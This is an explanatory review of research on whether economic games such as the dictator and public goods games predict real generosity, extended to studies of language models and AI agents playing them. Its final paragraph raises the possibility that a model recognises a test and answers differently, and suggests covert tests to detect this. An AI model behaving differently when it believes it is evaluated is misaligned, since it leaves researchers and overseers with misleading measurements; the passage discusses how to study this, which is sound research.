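Each of these studies compared one game with one behaviour, and researchers who find no relationship may never publish that result. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, therefore compared many games with many behaviours and reported every correlation. According to their 2015 working paper of the same title, the 363 participants, mostly current and former students in London, came to the laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kind acts, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, each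 once.

On the third day, participants did an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins. As each one left, a research assistant made one of five requests.

| Request | People | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two large, light boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
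| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The seven games produced eight kinds of decision, which gave 40 correlations with the five requests. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that only one was significant, between the amount people sent in a trust game and their gifts to the children's charity, and that it was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. About two significant results would be expected by chance. The games predicted self-reported kind acts slightly better, with three of the eight correlations significant, but none was above 0.2.

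Each request reached only 44 to 73 people, and some games had data for only half of them. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be significant in only about one in six tests. But if all 40 true correlations were that large, five or six should have been significant. About two-thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were significant, so those decisions were not pure noise. People who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the next, but they did not tend to be more generous when they met the research assistant outside.

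Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also reviewed earlier studies that compared behaviour in games with behaviour elsewhere. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7% of the correlations in those studies were significant and that the average was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 means that one behaviour explains about 2% of the variation in the other. If a single choice in a game and a single choice outside it each have a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.28, which explains about 8%. Selective publication would instead inflate the average, because significant correlations are easier to publish.

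### Making the game more like the request

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether the games predict so little because they lack the circumstances of real decisions. In three steps, they made the dictator game more like a charity collection, and they measured how well each version predicted what people gave to a real collector. Most of the 440 participants were students. A few days after the game, they returned for unrelated tasks and received €15 in cash. As they crossed a university square afterwards, a woman with a collection bucket asked them to donate to a charity.

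| Version of the game (€5 to divide) | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| The recipient is another participant | 0.21 |
| The recipient is a charity | about 0.18 |
| The recipient is a charity, and the dictator has earned the money | about 0.58 |
| The same, and a collector at the laboratory door asks for the money | 0.65 |

Replacing the participant receiving the money with a charity did not improve the prediction. When the money came from the experimenter, people who gave nothing in the square had given the charity €1.96 on average in the game. The correlation rose sharply once participants had earned the money by typing sequences of letters and symbols, which fits the finding that dictators treat earned money very differently from a windfall. Adding a collector raised the correlation a little more, but not significantly.

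None of the changes improved the prediction of a second behaviour, whether people followed up an email about volunteering. Wang and Navarro-Martinez conclude that a game can predict a particular behaviour if it closely resembles that behaviour. They do not conclude that people have one level of generosity that a better game would reveal.

The last version is nearly the same decision as the one in the square, so its correlation of 0.65 is also a rough estimate of how consistently people respond to the same request. That estimate may be too high if people remembered what they had given and wanted to be consistent. If single choices in the standard game and in the square both have a reliability of 0.65, the true correlation behind the 0.21 is only about 0.32. Chance variation would then explain part of the weak link between the standard game and the donation, and the difference between the two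 situations would explain more.

### The games as a social thermometer

Weak correlations are also hard to interpret because researchers don't agree on which behaviour a game should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used such games without field data. Of these, 34 linked the games to behaviour elsewhere, naming 46 different settings, including charity, tipping, taxation, health care and household bargaining. With so many settings to choose from, a researcher can explain away a missing correlation by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, and can find an analogy for any correlation that does appear.

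In 2008 the philosopher Francesco Guala compared the ultimatum game to a portable thermometer. As Jiménez-Buedo describes his account, economists first used the game to test their theory of selfish players, and once they knew that the theory failed, they used the game as a measuring device. A traveler with a thermometer can find out that water boils at different temperatures on the coast and on a high plateau. In the same way, a researcher can run one standard game in different societies to find out how sensitive people are to social norms.

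The anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. They often offered only about 20% of the money, while players in Los Angeles offered close to half, and Machiguenga responders almost never refused. Henrich linked this to their limited experience of trade, since families met most of their own needs. The result led to a larger project, in which researchers ran ultimatum, dictator and public goods games in 15 small-scale societies in South America, Africa and Asia. Some of these societies played very differently from city dwellers in rich countries, who play similarly even in cities as far apart as Ljubljana and Tel Aviv.

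Jiménez-Buedo accepts these results but disputes that the game measures sensitivity to norms. If it did, the Machiguenga's low offers would mean that they care less about norms than people in Los Angeles. She considers this absurd, because they are surely as sensitive as anyone else to their own norms. Henrich's interviews and years of fieldwork suggest another explanation, which he could not have learned from the offers alone. The Machiguenga saw the game as fun, and responders thought of a low offer as bad luck in the draw for roles, not as an insult. In her view, they were in effect playing a different game with the same instructions.

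Defining generosity as whatever dictators give could be a harmless first step if researchers then used their results to improve both the definition and the game. The philosopher Hasok Chang has described how scientists did this with temperature, starting with crude thermometers and a vague concept and using each to improve the other. But Jiménez-Buedo argues that researchers who use the games mostly don't work this way. They take the same gift as a sign of altruism in one study, of obedience to norms in another and of ethnic bias in a third, and they rarely revise any of these ideas in light of the results.

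This is somewhat unfair to economists who have revised their ideas, for example from a dislike of inequality to a wish to look fair or to follow a norm. But the results of Blanco and colleagues support her on the main point. They estimated from one game how much weight each student put on being ahead. If the games measured the same preference, that estimate should predict the student's choices in the others, but it did little to predict them in two of the other three.

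### Comparing two versions of a game

Jiménez-Buedo herself accepts the best reply to this criticism, which is that a researcher can compare two versions of a game even if neither measures a trait accurately. Random assignment makes the two groups equally altruistic, equally worried about their image and equally tired, apart from chance, so these influences cancel out when the researcher subtracts one average gift from the other. Jiménez-Buedo concludes that the games are better suited to testing hypotheses than to measuring traits.

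In a study by Whitt and Wilson in postwar Bosnia, dictators gave more to recipients from their own ethnic group than to those from other groups. The gifts might express altruism, a sense of duty or fear of disapproval. Whichever the motive, it was weaker toward other groups, which was what Whitt and Wilson wanted to know. Acting on their preferences also cost the dictators money, unlike answering a survey about tolerance.

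Chance variation in single choices is also much less of a problem when comparing the averages of two groups. It weakens a correlation however many people take part, but it only makes the estimated difference between groups less precise, which a larger sample can correct. With the usual standard deviation of about 23 percentage points and 200 dictators in each group, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points. If nearly everyone gave the same amount, the game would be useless for ranking people by generosity, but the effect of a new instruction would be easy to detect.

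Comparing two versions of a game can show that a change raised or lowered gifts in that game, but not which motive the change affected. Changing the rules may also alter what participants think the study is about, as the option to take money may have done.

The reply also doesn't cover comparisons between populations, because researchers can't randomly assign people to groups such as women, students or the Machiguenga. Two populations may differ in wealth, schooling and how they understand the game, and these differences remain after the subtraction. A researcher can still run the same pair of games in both populations and compare the effects, for example by testing whether the responder's power to refuse raises offers more in one society than in the other. But this also requires both populations to see that power in the same way, which may not be true of the Machiguenga, whose responders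 almost never used it.

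## Language models as players

Since 2023, researchers have also given these games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write the rules into a prompt, ask for a decision, and usually repeat the prompt many times because the answers vary. Some want to know how fairly a model divides money before people let it make decisions for them. Others hope to simulate human participants because experiments with real ones are slow and expensive. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites the economist John Horton, who described language models in 2023 as "computational models of humans". Other researchers study how AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own, treat each other.

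### Equal splits and changes of wording

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran the dictator game on eight models from eight companies, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The basic prompt gave the model $10 to divide with another participant. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of this prompt and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and setting. They then tried eight amounts, eight units and eight system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message).

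In dictator games, most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give about 28% on average. When models departed from the equal split, they mostly gave more than half, except for Qwen 2.5, which kept more for itself more often than the others did. Gemini gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people give a smaller share. It was also far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

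Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. But a long one that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made several models, including those from Google and OpenAI, markedly more generous. The one from Anthropic, Claude's developer, had little effect. A model may therefore divide money differently in a finished product than in a test without that product's system prompt.

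Models that write out their reasoning before answering tend to give less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran each game 100 times on models with and without this feature. In their public goods game, each of four players contributed everything or nothing, and the pot doubled, so the marginal per capita return was 0.5.

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Average dictator gift, without | Average dictator gift, with | Contributed to the public good, without | Contributed to the public good, with |
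|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47.3% | 29.7% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41.0% | 32.1% | 99% | 93% |

All of these models are now out of date, so the table is mainly of historical interest. The effect of reasoning on contributions ranged from almost nothing for Claude to nearly 100 percentage points for Gemini, but the two models in a row can differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado tested the effect of reasoning within one model, GPT-4o, by making it work through the decision in steps. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% after 15 steps.

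In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in small open models, mainly Qwen3. They first checked whether the models' choices were consistent, for example whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Reasoning made the choices more consistent. This matters for the dictator game because, if a model's preferences are inconsistent, its gift is a poor guide to what it would do next.

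One study measured how sadness changed what language models gave in a dictator game, where the model had $5 to $15 and could give any whole number of dollars. The researchers induced sadness either by describing it in the prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activity. Sad people give more in some experiments, and the reasoning models did too, while the other models responded less consistently. When the prompt described the emotion, the models kept a neutral tone and used the sadness as a premise in their reasoning, so they may have applied a common idea of how sad people behave.

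### Changing a model's gifts from the inside

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the activity inside a language model that leads it to give. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, divide 100 units of money. With a neutral prompt, it gave away 46.4% on average. With two other prompts that differed by a single word, it gave away an average of 49.1% when assigned a generous character and 22.1% when assigned a selfish one.

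The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", which often correspond to recognisable meanings. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, then reran the generous prompt with some of these features set to their values under the selfish one.

Most of the effect came from features that are more active when the model solves problems in several steps. Changing these lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the features linked to quick associations lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. The multi-step features account for a little over a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts.

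Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into one adjustment and applied it to other games under a neutral prompt. In the trust game, the model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the adjustment in the generous direction and fell to 2.8% with it in the selfish direction. Public goods contributions moved the same way. The adjustment hardly changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it does not push all numbers up or down.

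This is more consistency between games than Blanco and colleagues found in people, whose dictator choices barely predicted their contributions. But the features were found by contrasting the words "generous" and "selfish", so they may represent how the model plays an assigned character. In that case, they would change the model's choices in every game without showing that it cares about the other player.

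### Models as stand-ins for people

Language models reproduce some human results. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes a 2024 study by Mei and co-authors in which models gave more in dictator and ultimatum games when told that a third party would observe them. The models were also more altruistic than the median human, probably because developers train them to be helpful and honest.

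A model can also match the human average while making very different choices. DeepSeek-R1 gave 27.6% on average, almost exactly the human figure. But its gifts had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, compared with about 23 for people, so it gave a little over a quarter in nearly every run. Human dictators often give nothing or exactly half.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models had 30 cents and could share any of it with a person presented as either "Bayesian" or "egalitarian". The median human gave the "Bayesian" nothing and the "egalitarian" 15 cents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave these same amounts in every run. GPT-4o's median gift was 15 cents to both. A researcher who used Claude as a stand-in for people would have correctly found that the "egalitarian" receives more, but would have concluded that everyone behaves this way.

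One remedy is to fit simulated players to human data first. *General Social Agents* (2025) does this with six dictator games in which people chose between two divisions, such as 400 for the recipient and 600 for the dictator, or 700 and 300. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) covers a wider set of games, including the public goods game. These simulated players are useful only if they also predict human choices in games they were not fitted to.

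### Agents that know each other's reputation

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues had AI agents play a helping game in which no pair met twice. They told each agent to maximise its own long-term earnings. In one version, only the two players involved knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient then sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers ran each version five times per model.

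| Model | Helped without messages | Helped with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Six of the eight models never helped when their reputation could not spread, which follows from their instructions. People in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment helped 32% of the time even when neither player's record was public.

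In theory, reputation can sustain help among selfish players if they put enough weight on the future. A payoff one round later must count for at least c/b of the same payoff now, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit. Refusing everyone is also stable, so the theory alone does not predict which outcome will occur. If the game has a known last round, selfish players should never help. In that version, the reasoning models mostly refused even with messages, but some of the other models kept helping. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives and are not less cooperative in general. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, describes reasoning models as free riders in public goods games.

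The content of the messages also mattered. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 without explaining which was good.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, separated the partner's reputation from the agent's own. They had five small open models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma with a partner who had a public score between −5 and 5. They told the agent in half of the prompts that its choice would go on its own public record, and in the other half that it was anonymous. The table gives the differences in cooperation, in percentage points, from 1,000 trials per group.

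| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Partner has a high score instead of a low one | +53 | +37 |
| Agent's own choice is public instead of anonymous | +12 | +4 |

The agents responded much more to a partner's record than to the prospect of having a record themselves. Each game ended after one round, so no later partner saw the choice, and the second row measures only the effect of a sentence in the prompt. The reasoning models also cooperated more than the others when they had no information about the partner (60% against 20%). Li and Shirado found the opposite in larger models.

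In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play a ten-round public goods game with a return of 0.3. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 and saw either what each agent had contributed or only the group's average. In the baseline, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Making individual contributions visible offset nearly all of this decline, about as much as adding one agent that always contributed everything.

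Afterwards, the agents played a single round with nine strangers, and most acted selfishly again. Hu and colleagues call GPT-4.1 a chameleon because, when its choices were public and two of the ten agents always gave everything, it became more cooperative than one would predict from its expectations of the others. The effect was only about 4 percentage points, and there were just three games for each combination of conditions. In Semmann and colleagues' experiment, human players also contributed less under a name that later helpers could not trace, which economists treat as ordinary reputation building.

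Records of past behaviour do not always increase cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) compares several ways of sustaining cooperation and finds reputation much less effective than letting the same agents meet repeatedly. More detailed records slightly reduced cooperation. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of indirect reciprocity. The messages in the helping game may have worked better because they included a judgement as well as a record.

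Reputation also affects more recent models. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that the prompt described as cooperative, competitive or unknown. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 702 games. The description affected these models much more than it affected people who had played the same game. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded mainly to the partner's reputation and actual behaviour. They differed most in the last round, where some kept cooperating and others regularly defected.

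### Strategies that players can read

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces the record of past choices with a written statement of how each player will choose. The dictator either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' statements and applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient. Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including a copy of itself, in both roles.

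Glass counts a payoff of v as ln(1 + v), so that extra money matters less to a player who already has some. When a dictator shares, the dictator then loses ln 61 − ln 31, or 0.68, and the recipient gains ln 31, or 3.43. A strategy therefore benefits from sharing with five others if that wins it one more share. The table is calculated from the 81 decisions that Glass reports. Its last column shows the result if players simply counted the money.

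| Strategy | Shares with | Gave a share | Got a share | Score | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 | 540 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who do not reward exploiters | 3 | 7 | 59.0 | 660 |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with an unconditional giver | 5 | 7 | 57.7 | 600 |
| Conditional cooperator | Those who return cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.3 | 540 |
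| Anti-exploiter | Those who seem kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 | 510 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would cooperate | 8 | 7 | 55.6 | 510 |
| Intelligence | Those whose choices depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 | 510 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 | 420 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 | 570 |

All seven conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones on Glass's score. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. If only money counted, Selfish would rise to third place, behind two conditional strategies. Glass reports that conditional cooperation does well across a wide range of payoffs.

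Some decisions also depend on the referee. Mirror shares if the other player would, so when it meets its copy, its rule allows both to share or both to take. Claude, the referee, chose sharing. Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeat the decisions as a check. In this tournament, the models interpret other players' rules, so the results are not evidence of the models' own generosity.

### Old problems, new problems and their controls

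Several weaknesses of the human experiments also affect experiments with language models. A request to divide money may suggest that one should give some away, and a model trained to be helpful may be especially likely to act on that suggestion. A double-blind procedure is impossible because the researcher reads every answer, so a prompt can only state that a choice is anonymous. Misunderstanding is easier to address. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) includes worked payoff examples in its public goods prompts, as careful experimenters do for people.

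The lack of real money is a more serious problem with models than with people, who at least know what $10 would buy them. Nobody receives what a model gives away, and the model has no use for what it keeps. One control is changing the units of the payoffs, which should make no difference when nothing is at stake. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) did this with five models. Cooperation changed by up to 64 percentage points, often in opposite directions for different models, and much of the change occurred at scales where people would see no meaningful difference. A stronger control would be paying a real recipient whatever the model gives and saying so in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by telling agents what to maximise, but their experiment then measures how well agents pursue an assigned goal.

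The games and their usual results are also in the training data. Tak and colleagues suggest this is one reason models reproduced the effects of emotion on ultimatum players so well. Recall of published results can't explain the dictator results, since most models gave about half, not the published average of 28%. The models may instead be repeating the split that people most often call fair.

To test whether models were copying familiar answers, de Melo and colleagues changed the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was best whatever the partner did. A model that did this would still sometimes defect in the new "harmony game". Some of the older models defected, while the newer ones almost always cooperated. This shows that the newer models respond to the payoffs, but what they have read about the original game may still affect them. Li and Shirado did not tell models how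 many rounds they would play, in case the models knew the literature on repeated games. Another control would be to use a game invented after the model's training ended.

Repeating a prompt gives a precise estimate of a model's response to that prompt, but it doesn't show how the response would change with different wording. GPT-4o's 100 dictator gifts had a standard deviation of 4 points, so the standard error of the average was only 0.4 points. Yet a one-word change in the prompt moved Llama's average gift by 27 points. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that a change in the experimental protocol significantly altered the answers of all four models it tested in about half of the games.

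The ten neutral wordings used by Einwiller and colleagues are a good start. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) went further in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, using many descriptions of seven games, including the dictator and public goods games. The descriptions of each game differed only in details that did not affect the payoffs. They fitted a simple rule to a model's choices under some descriptions and used it to predict choices under another. This rule often predicted worse than one fitted directly to the other description. Reasoning improved the predictions on average, though not in every case.

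Finally, a model may recognise a test and answer accordingly. The dictator prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) states that the model is paired with another player and must divide $100, which is easy to identify as the dictator game. de Melo and colleagues came closest to a control by giving the models the same cover story as human participants, but the payoffs were still those of a prisoner's dilemma. A better test would resemble the bus stop study with casino chips, where people did not know they were in an experiment. For example, an agent doing an ordinary job might have to divide a computing budget between its own task and another agent's. Researchers could then compare its choice with its answer to the standard prompt and search its written reasoning for mentions of the game, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.
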